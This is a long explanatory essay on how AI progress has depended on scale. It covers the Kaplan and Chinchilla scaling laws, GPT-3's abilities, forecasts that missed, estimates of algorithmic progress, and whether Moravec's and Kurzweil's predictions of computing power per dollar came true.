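A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always 5%, the loss is about 3.0. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has to level off above zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on size, data and computation. Most of them worked at OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco. They used transformers, a design from 2017 in which each token can draw information directly from any earlier token in the passage, so the signal doesn't have to survive a long chain of time steps as it does in a recurrent network. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5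 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Three formulas fitted the results, each for the case where the other two quantities are not the bottleneck:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

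Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3.0, the formula gives:

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 22% |

A million times as much compute therefore only halves the loss, so a sceptic could have accepted the formula and still thought larger models were a waste of money.

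Some other findings contradicted older beliefs about neural networks. Depth mattered little once a model had a few layers. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Large models also learned more than small ones from the same number of tokens, and a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much data to keep overfitting under control.

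Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own formulas had to fail. Under their recipe for spending compute, the training data grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the minimum predicted for that amount of data. The two predictions crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though the researchers warned that both numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten.

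### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it beat the previous records on several language tests without being trained on them. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. It could also write a page of fairly coherent text, but on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. It was far worse than specialised systems at translation and summarising, but OpenAI expected it to improve with more compute and data.

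GPT-3 tested that expectation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of much the same design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and about three million times as many as LeNet-5. Its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, roughly five trillion times the compute that Bell Labs had used for its first zip-code reader.

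The loss kept falling about as predicted. The formula Kaplan and colleagues published a few months before GPT-3 gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, while the curve OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The comparison is loose because the training text was different, but the earlier formula was based on models less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

GPT-3's abilities were harder to foresee. A user could write a few examples of a task, followed by a new case, and the model would often complete the new case correctly, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. Given examples of sums, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with 80%. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the group searched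 its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Its mistakes also included failures to carry a 1, an error that recalling memorised answers would be unlikely to produce.

On analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. In another experiment, about 80 people per model tried to distinguish short news articles written by people from ones written by a model. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, barely better than guessing.

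GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that seem easy. It could almost never spell a word backwards, even after many examples, and it got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one statement follows from another. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in August 2020 that it had no idea what it was talking about. In one of their tests, a very thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. That autumn LeCun compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes, which might set altitude records but would never get there.

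People who were more impressed were also surprised. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had kept improving with size "to the surprise of most (including myself)". After looking at models of up to 17 billion parameters, he had thought that the gains from size were starting to shrink, and that by 100 billion it might be hard to justify going further. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that experts at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also called the effect of the larger scale surprising.

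Not everyone changed their mind in 2020. Branwen complained that most researchers had barely noticed GPT-3, and that many thought it absurd to spend a hundred times more on a successor.

### What a smooth curve hides

Someone who knew GPT-3's loss in advance could not have predicted from it that the model would be able to add two-digit numbers, mainly because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with addition.

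A model could learn arithmetic, or fail to, without anyone being able to tell from the loss curve. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Its loss on each of these tokens is 4.6. If it learns to add perfectly, that loss falls to zero, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00046. The first tenfold increase in compute in the table above lowers the average loss by about 700 times as much.

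The scoring method can also make steady improvement look sudden. Brown and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. If an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 8% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. So part of a sudden jump may come from the scoring, although the jump still matters to a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

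Kaplan and colleagues had warned about this before GPT-3 existed. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing which technologies are behind it.

Branwen made a bolder argument from the same fact. A model first learns which letters and words are common, which lowers the loss greatly, and then learns grammar. Its remaining mistakes are rare ones about who is alive, what melts and what follows from what. Each hardly affects the average loss, but fixing them takes something like understanding, so the last small reductions in loss should be the most valuable. He admitted that he had never found this convincing before GPT-3, because it felt like a magic trick. Learning such things might have needed more text than exists, or the models might have used their whole capacity to memorise facts. The argument also gives no estimate of how much computation is needed,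 which only an experiment could show.

### Too large for their training text

OpenAI also used its formulas to recommend how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. With ten times as much compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold. Other companies followed this advice and built models with up to 530 billion parameters, most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens.

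In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, concluded that these models were much too large for their data. They had trained more than 400 models to test this. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the step size, which engineers shrink during training. The small steps at the end lower the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for all their models. Loss measured halfway through a long schedule doesn't yet include the effect of the small steps, so it makes a short training run look worse than it would if the schedule had ended there.

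Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a single formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter.

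The numbers in this formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the positions and colours of about 240 dots off a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. The published values didn't fit the dots well. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the group's other two methods and its own choice of 20. One cause was simple rounding: writing 0.2849 as 0.28 made the data term about 13% too large for a typical training set. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, because the DeepMind group had averaged the errors when it should have added them up. The group confirmed this. The corrected formula is

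loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice survived.

DeepMind had tested the advice on a full-sized model. It already had Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and now it spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. The corrected formula shows what the trade achieved:

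| | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predicted loss differs by only about 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and the model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. A network's size alone was a poor guide to its quality. The scaling claim was always about size, data and compute together, and Chinchilla is good evidence that people who quoted only the parameter count had misunderstood it.

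Later work on these formulas gives some reason for caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in how researchers fit the curves can lead to quite different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice holds up well.

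### How far off were the forecasts?

Researchers could now forecast the loss itself very well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began.

Forecasts of the models' abilities were much less accurate. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several tests over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but the best score in June 2022 was already 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best result was Chinchilla's 67.5%.

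The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical text. Minerva attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With a single attempt per problem it scored 33.6%, which would still have beaten the forecast easily. The forecasters were skilled at prediction in general, but most were not AI researchers, so the contest shows how surprised careful outsiders were.

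AI Impacts has surveyed authors at the leading machine-learning conferences, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the combined answers gave this a 50% chance.

| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The date hardly moved during the six years in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. It then moved 13 years closer in one year, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. The respondents were not the same people each time, but the samples were large, and a jump of that size suggests that many researchers hadn't expected what they saw in 2022 and 2023. The dates themselves are less trustworthy, because the 2023 respondents gave 2116 when asked about the automation of all occupations, which ought to mean nearly the same thing.

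In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The experts' forecast was the better of the two, but both groups had thought this very unlikely.

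In all these cases, people expected too little. Most of the cases involve tests that a computer can mark and that companies were competing to beat, which is where one would expect the fastest progress.

### Where experts expected too much

Forecasts about self-driving cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year. Tesla started its first paid robotaxi service in June 2025, in one city, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

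Hinton made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and he later admitted he was wrong about the timing. He had thought mainly about reading images, which is only part of the job.

In Steinhardt's contest, too, progress was slower than the forecasters expected on one test, which measured how well image classifiers handle pictures deliberately altered to fool them.

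Power laws help explain these failures. A language model can be useful even if it makes a mistake in every tenth answer, but a self-driving car has to be right nearly all the time. If driving errors fell with more data as quickly as the errors in Baidu's speech experiments did, cutting them a thousandfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Driving surely has a different exponent, and engineers can also make cars safer in other ways, such as with extra sensors and detailed maps. But someone who watched a network go from useless to fairly good in a few years could easily underestimate how much more it had to improve to be reliable.

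### Where the extra computation went

Larger training runs have continued to lower the loss, but the corrected formula gives smaller returns than Kaplan's did. Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%. It would also take 4.4 trillion tokens, and the next tenfold increase would take 14 trillion. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that this kind of training would end because there was only one internet to learn from, even though computers were still improving.

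Companies have also had to consider the cost of running their models. A model that answers millions of questions a day can use more computation answering them than it used in training, so a smaller model trained for longer may be cheaper overall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, and that developers train some models far beyond it to make them cheap to run.

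From 2024 a growing share of computation went into reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a language model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and gradient descent makes the successful attempts more likely. Training is then no longer limited to text that people have written. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on an American mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71%. The model also learned to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the accuracy of its first such model, o1, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. By mid-2025 Musk's company xAI claimed to have used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for one of its models as on predicting text.

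A comparison from February 2025 shows why companies moved in this direction. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, had no training in long reasoning. It scored 37% on the same mathematics exam, up from 9% for the company's earlier general-purpose model, so the larger training run had clearly helped. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87%. This is one exam in a subject where answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning may not work as well for writing or giving advice.

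The strict scaling claim requires the method to stay much the same. Reinforcement learning only loosely meets that condition, although the networks are still transformers and gradient descent still sets their parameters. Combining it with next-token training also makes the original formulas less useful, since they forecast only how well a model predicts the next token.

In 2020 Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their approach, let alone start an arms race. But he asked whether people would soon be casually discussing models 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, images and video, and combined with reinforcement learning and planning. In October 2025 he added a note answering "Roughly, yes."

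## How much of the progress came from scale, and how much from new methods?

If the ideas of the 1990s needed only more computing power, a network from that time should do about as well as a modern one when both get the same amount. Aaronson allows one exception to this view, the transformer, but says it "probably just saves you a few years of scaling anyway". He also cites Sutskever's remark that, beyond a few simple ideas, progress took only massive investments in computing power and training data, and faith that they would pay off. His evidence is the GPT series, whose versions differ mainly in compute and data. But those models are all transformers, so comparing them can't show how a 1990s network would have done.

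### The zip-code reader after 33 years

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the first Bell Labs zip-code reader, following the 1989 paper as closely as he could. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on the original Sun workstation. That is nearly 3,000 times faster, and he hadn't tried to optimize for speed. The original digits have probably been lost, so he used MNIST images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, as many as the original dataset had. His copy had a test error of 4.09%, compared with 5.0% in 1989.

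He then kept the network the same size and added modern methods one after another. Each of the first five rows below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Method | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern formula for the error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Newer version of gradient descent | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
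| 1989 method, more digits | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the changes, more digits | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The modern methods removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or more labelled digits, but they needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Not all of the methods were new. The largest single improvement came from shifting the images by up to a pixel, and Bell Labs was already training LeNet-5 on distorted images by 1995.

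More data helped less. With the 1989 method, training on seven times as many digits removed a third of the errors. Karpathy went through them 100 times, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months. With the modern methods, the extra digits lowered the error only from 1.59% to 1.25%, a difference of about seven digits out of 2,007, which could easily be chance.

By then he was running out of easy improvements, and he thought further large gains would need a larger network. He didn't build one, so his experiment only measures what modern methods do for a tiny network. He also tried a transformer for images with about as many parameters as the 1989 network, but couldn't get it to do as well as the convolutional design, which suggests that how much a modern method helps can depend on the network's size.

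### Converting methods into compute

Researchers compare new methods with scale by measuring how much training compute a method saves. A method that reaches the same score with half the compute counts as a twofold gain. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this measure to image recognition and found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, which means the amount needed had halved about every 15 months.

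Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models, using published results from 231 models of 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula much like DeepMind's, except that a model from a later year counts as larger, and as having more training text, than it really has:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

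Ho and colleagues' best estimate is that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and the rest to methods.

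They warn against taking the figure of 22,000 too literally, since no two models in their data differ by even 10,000-fold in efficiency. Methods improved and compute grew over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that a better method helps small and large models by the same factor.

### Why the later estimates disagree

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments commission from a panel of experts, still relies on a 2024 study for its estimate that efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year. That is equivalent to a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Other recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Their main method gives about sixfold a year, and another gives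 twentyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including the training they get after learning to predict text.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gets a lower figure from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with freely downloadable models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price fell about 3.2-fold a year. This figure measures the cost of running a model, so it may not match the savings in training.

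These differences grow large over several years, since a threefold annual gain compounds to about 700-fold in six years and a tenfold gain to a million-fold. Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. As an example of how badly the measurements can go wrong, he compares GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a 244-million-fold gain.

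Ho also doubts that methods alone could account for a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data.

This has some experimental support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest methods by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, engineers had trained a classifier to select the text that would improve a model most. The gain from choosing better text is hard to call scaling, and it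 doesn't come from a better network either. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from the good text even when it is mixed with bad.

Some progress that seems to come from better methods really comes from scale, because it relies on a large model that someone else has already trained. DistilBERT, a small language model, learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if you count only the small model's training, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

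### Taking the improvements out again

A more direct test is to put old parts back into a modern network. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components such as its activation function, its way of encoding word order and its step-size schedule with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

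The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, would give a total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements the group didn't test, small models had gained less than a hundredfold, far below 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size. They trained transformers and LSTMs of up to about 29 million and 20 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

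transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training can remove. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the loss by 19% for a transformer and by 14% for an LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Putting back all the older transformer components at once hardly changed how quickly the transformer's loss fell as compute increased.

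Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. The better balance between model size and training text that DeepMind recommended multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes together multiply it by about 2.6. The first two changes account for most of the total gain of about 3,400-fold.

This extends the curve a long way, since the 2023 runs used about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM experiments. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from about 500 to 36,000. Engineers have also spent years working out how to train large transformers, and few have done the same for large LSTMs, so the LSTM might do better with similar effort. On the other hand, the group used passages of only 128 tokens, which may have helped the LSTM, because transformers seem to gain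 more from long passages. I trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but I consider 352 a rough guess.

### Why the credit can't be divided

Suppose a laboratory begins with an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ FLOP and ends with a transformer trained on 10²⁰. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 5.4 million times its original compute to do as well. The transformer's share of that depends on when the laboratory makes the switch:

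| Order | Gain from the transformer | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Switch first, then scale up | 15× | 360,000× |
| Scale up first, then switch | 540× | 10,000× |

Both rows multiply to the same total, and neither order is more correct. The transformer and extra compute each make the other more valuable, so there is no single right way to divide the credit between them.

This also makes estimates of yearly progress less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The company invents nothing, so the 63% comes entirely from scaling up. Some of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and his colleagues found in 2024 probably came from scaling up in the same way, so their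 division between scale and methods gives methods too much credit, or at least credits the wrong years.

### Processors that have to wait

All of these comparisons count operations, but a laboratory also cares how many days the training takes. A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time:

new state = f(old state, next token)

With 1,000 tokens, the computer has to do 1,000 steps in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Extra processors can share the arithmetic within a step or work on other passages, but they can't begin step 500 until step 499 is finished.

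During training, the whole passage is already available, and each layer of a transformer can process all 1,000 tokens at once because it doesn't pass a state from one token to the next. For each token, the layer averages information from that token and the ones before it, weighted by how well they match. The computer finds all the matches with a large matrix multiplication, which is what graphics cards do best. A transformer with 50 layers therefore needs about 50 stages, however long the passage is. It does more arithmetic on long passages, since the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length, but its processors spend less time idle. This helps only in training and in reading a prompt, because the model still writes one token at a time.

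Patel and Han argue that better network designs mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, and only secondarily because they saved compute. An estimate in FLOP leaves out the first benefit entirely. If Patel and Han are right, some of the million-fold growth in compute that Ho and his colleagues credit to scale was possible only because of new methods.

### Was it a few years?

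Aaronson's guess does well on the numbers. Ho and his colleagues put the transformer's saving at 7.2-fold in their 2024 study, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and Hernandez and Brown found 61-fold for translation from English to French. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so each saving corresponds to a delay:

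| Estimate of the transformer's saving | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|
| 7.2× (average over language models) | 1.4 |
| 10× to 50× (large scale) | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 61× (translation) | 2.9 |
| 352× (extended to 2023) | 4.2 |

All of these delays can fairly be described as "a few years", but the delay gets longer as models grow. By the fitted curves, each further year of compute growth adds about 0.4 years to it. Money is also a limit. At 352 times the compute, an LSTM that matched a $10 million transformer would cost $3.5 billion to train, and few investors would have funded that when the LSTM's curve flattened sooner. The LSTM would also have left many of its processors idle.

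The same arithmetic for all the improvements since 2012 gives about six years using Gundlach's total and seven using the 22,000-fold estimate. But these studies start after the 1990s, once researchers had already found better starting weights and rectified units, and Gundlach's group trained even its LSTM with a modern version of gradient descent. A 20-layer sigmoid network might never have caught up, because of its vanishing gradients.

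The progress required new network designs as well as scale. Nobody could have got GPT-3 just by making the networks of 1995 a million times larger. But the principle of learning didn't have to change, and engineers still use backpropagation and gradient descent, as Bell Labs did in 1989. New designs made these methods work at a large scale, but small experiments gave little reason to choose them. Karpathy's tiny transformer did worse than a design from 1989, so a researcher of that time who had thought of the transformer and tested it on zip codes would probably have rejected it.

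## Did computing power per dollar reach brain scale on schedule, and did AI follow?

Moravec forecast in 1998 that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his estimate for the human brain, in the 2020s. On a reasonable count, it did around 2025. Kurzweil forecast at least a hundred times as much computing for the same money, at first by 2019 and in a later forecast by 2023, and was badly wrong. AI has advanced a long way in the same years, but mostly because companies spent far more than $1,000 on computing.

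### What $1,000 buys

Epoch AI tracks how much computing companies get for the money they spend on AI chips. Its unit is the bit-operation: operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. A chip that does 1,000 operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore does 8,000 bit-operations a second. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought

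1,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² ÷ 8 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second

This is nearly twice Moravec's figure. Epoch's quarterly numbers imply that the average passed 10¹⁴ around the start of 2025.

Nobody can buy just $1,000 worth of these chips, though, since Epoch puts the price of one Nvidia H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Moravec was thinking of a machine an ordinary buyer could own, and the closest equivalent today is a gaming graphics card. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It can perform at most about 105 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, the usual size in personal computers in 1998. That is 5.2 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, about half of Moravec's figure.

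In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ and moved his date from 2019 to about 2023.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Date | What that price bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 | 10¹³ in 2003, for about half the price |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 | 1.1 × 10¹³ (32-bit) in 2017, for $699 |
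| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s | 5.2 × 10¹³ (32-bit) or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ (8-bit) in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 | About 1.6 × 10¹³ (32-bit) in 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 | About 7 × 10¹³ (8-bit) in early 2023 |

The first row is for a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers that Virginia Tech built in 2003 for about $5.2 million. The 32-bit figures are for Nvidia gaming cards at list price, and the 8-bit figures come from Epoch's averages.

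### How firm is the result for Moravec?

Estimates of computing power per dollar depend most on the length of the numbers used. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when it came out in 2022, did about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $1,599. Its successor, released over two years later, did almost exactly as many per dollar. Epoch's measure, by contrast, has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Chip designers have concentrated on circuits that multiply tables of short numbers, because neural networks tolerate rounding. An H100 does only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, or 2.6 trillion per $1,000, which is a fortieth of what Moravec thought was needed.

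Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds for AI chips and warns that they may understate real performance, since training typically uses shorter numbers. The 32-bit count is closer to what Moravec meant, because he arrived at his figure by counting instructions on ordinary processors, although eight bits seem a reasonable precision for comparison with the brain, given his guess that a synapse stores one byte. Dividing bit-operations by eight also assumes that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, which is only roughly true.

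Epoch's figures are also for peak speed and include only the price of the chip or card. If the rest of the machine doubles the price and real programs reach 40% of peak speed, $1,000 bought 3.5 × 10¹³ useful eight-bit operations per second at the end of 2025. At 49% growth a year, that number would reach 10¹⁴ in 2028, still within the decade Moravec forecast.

Adjusting for inflation helps his forecast. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so his $1,000 is now about $2,000, the list price of an RTX 5090. That card does slightly more than 10¹⁴ operations per second, but the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

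Moravec's forecast was therefore about right, give or take a few years. Personal computers had just over 100 MIPS in 1997, and reaching the level of the 2025 gaming card took about 19 doublings in 28 years, or one every 18 months. The yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s didn't last, but his forecast covered a whole decade, which left enough room for the slower pace.

### Why Kurzweil's date failed

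Kurzweil's appendix contains the formula behind his date:

operations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent in the formula itself grows exponentially, so the predicted doubling time keeps shrinking, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. Epoch measures 1.7 years, or about 20 months. The formula fitted the whole twentieth century, but because its doubling time is now too short, it gives about 10¹⁷ operations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025, some 600 times what that money actually bought.

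His forecast in the book's main text was more cautious than the one in its appendix. AI Impacts cites a passage in which he predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second only in the early 2030s. If Epoch's trend continues, that will happen in about 2042.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that even Kurzweil's own later data fall two orders of magnitude short of 10¹⁶ operations per second per $1,000 in 2023. It adds that his 2024 sequel still discusses the trend but makes no numerical forecasts from it. The article projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2045, where Kurzweil had forecast 10²⁶. The article's projection looks too pessimistic, since Epoch's trend reaches 10¹⁶ in about 2036.

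He tended to expect other developments too soon as well. According to the same article, volunteers on the forum LessWrong checked 172 of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. But many of the predictions that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020.

### The missing memory

Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes) of memory, which is still far too expensive. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little. In 2025, $1,000 bought at most a few hundred gigabytes of ordinary computer memory. Hard disks could hold 100 terabytes for perhaps $2,000, but reading all of it would take about a day, and Moravec's rule was that a computer should run through its memory in about a second.

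He allowed for exceptions such as audio and video processors and the controllers of fast aircraft, which have many MIPS for each megabyte. Graphics cards began as video processors, so their proportions might not have surprised him. But he expected robots that deal with people to need the usual ratio.

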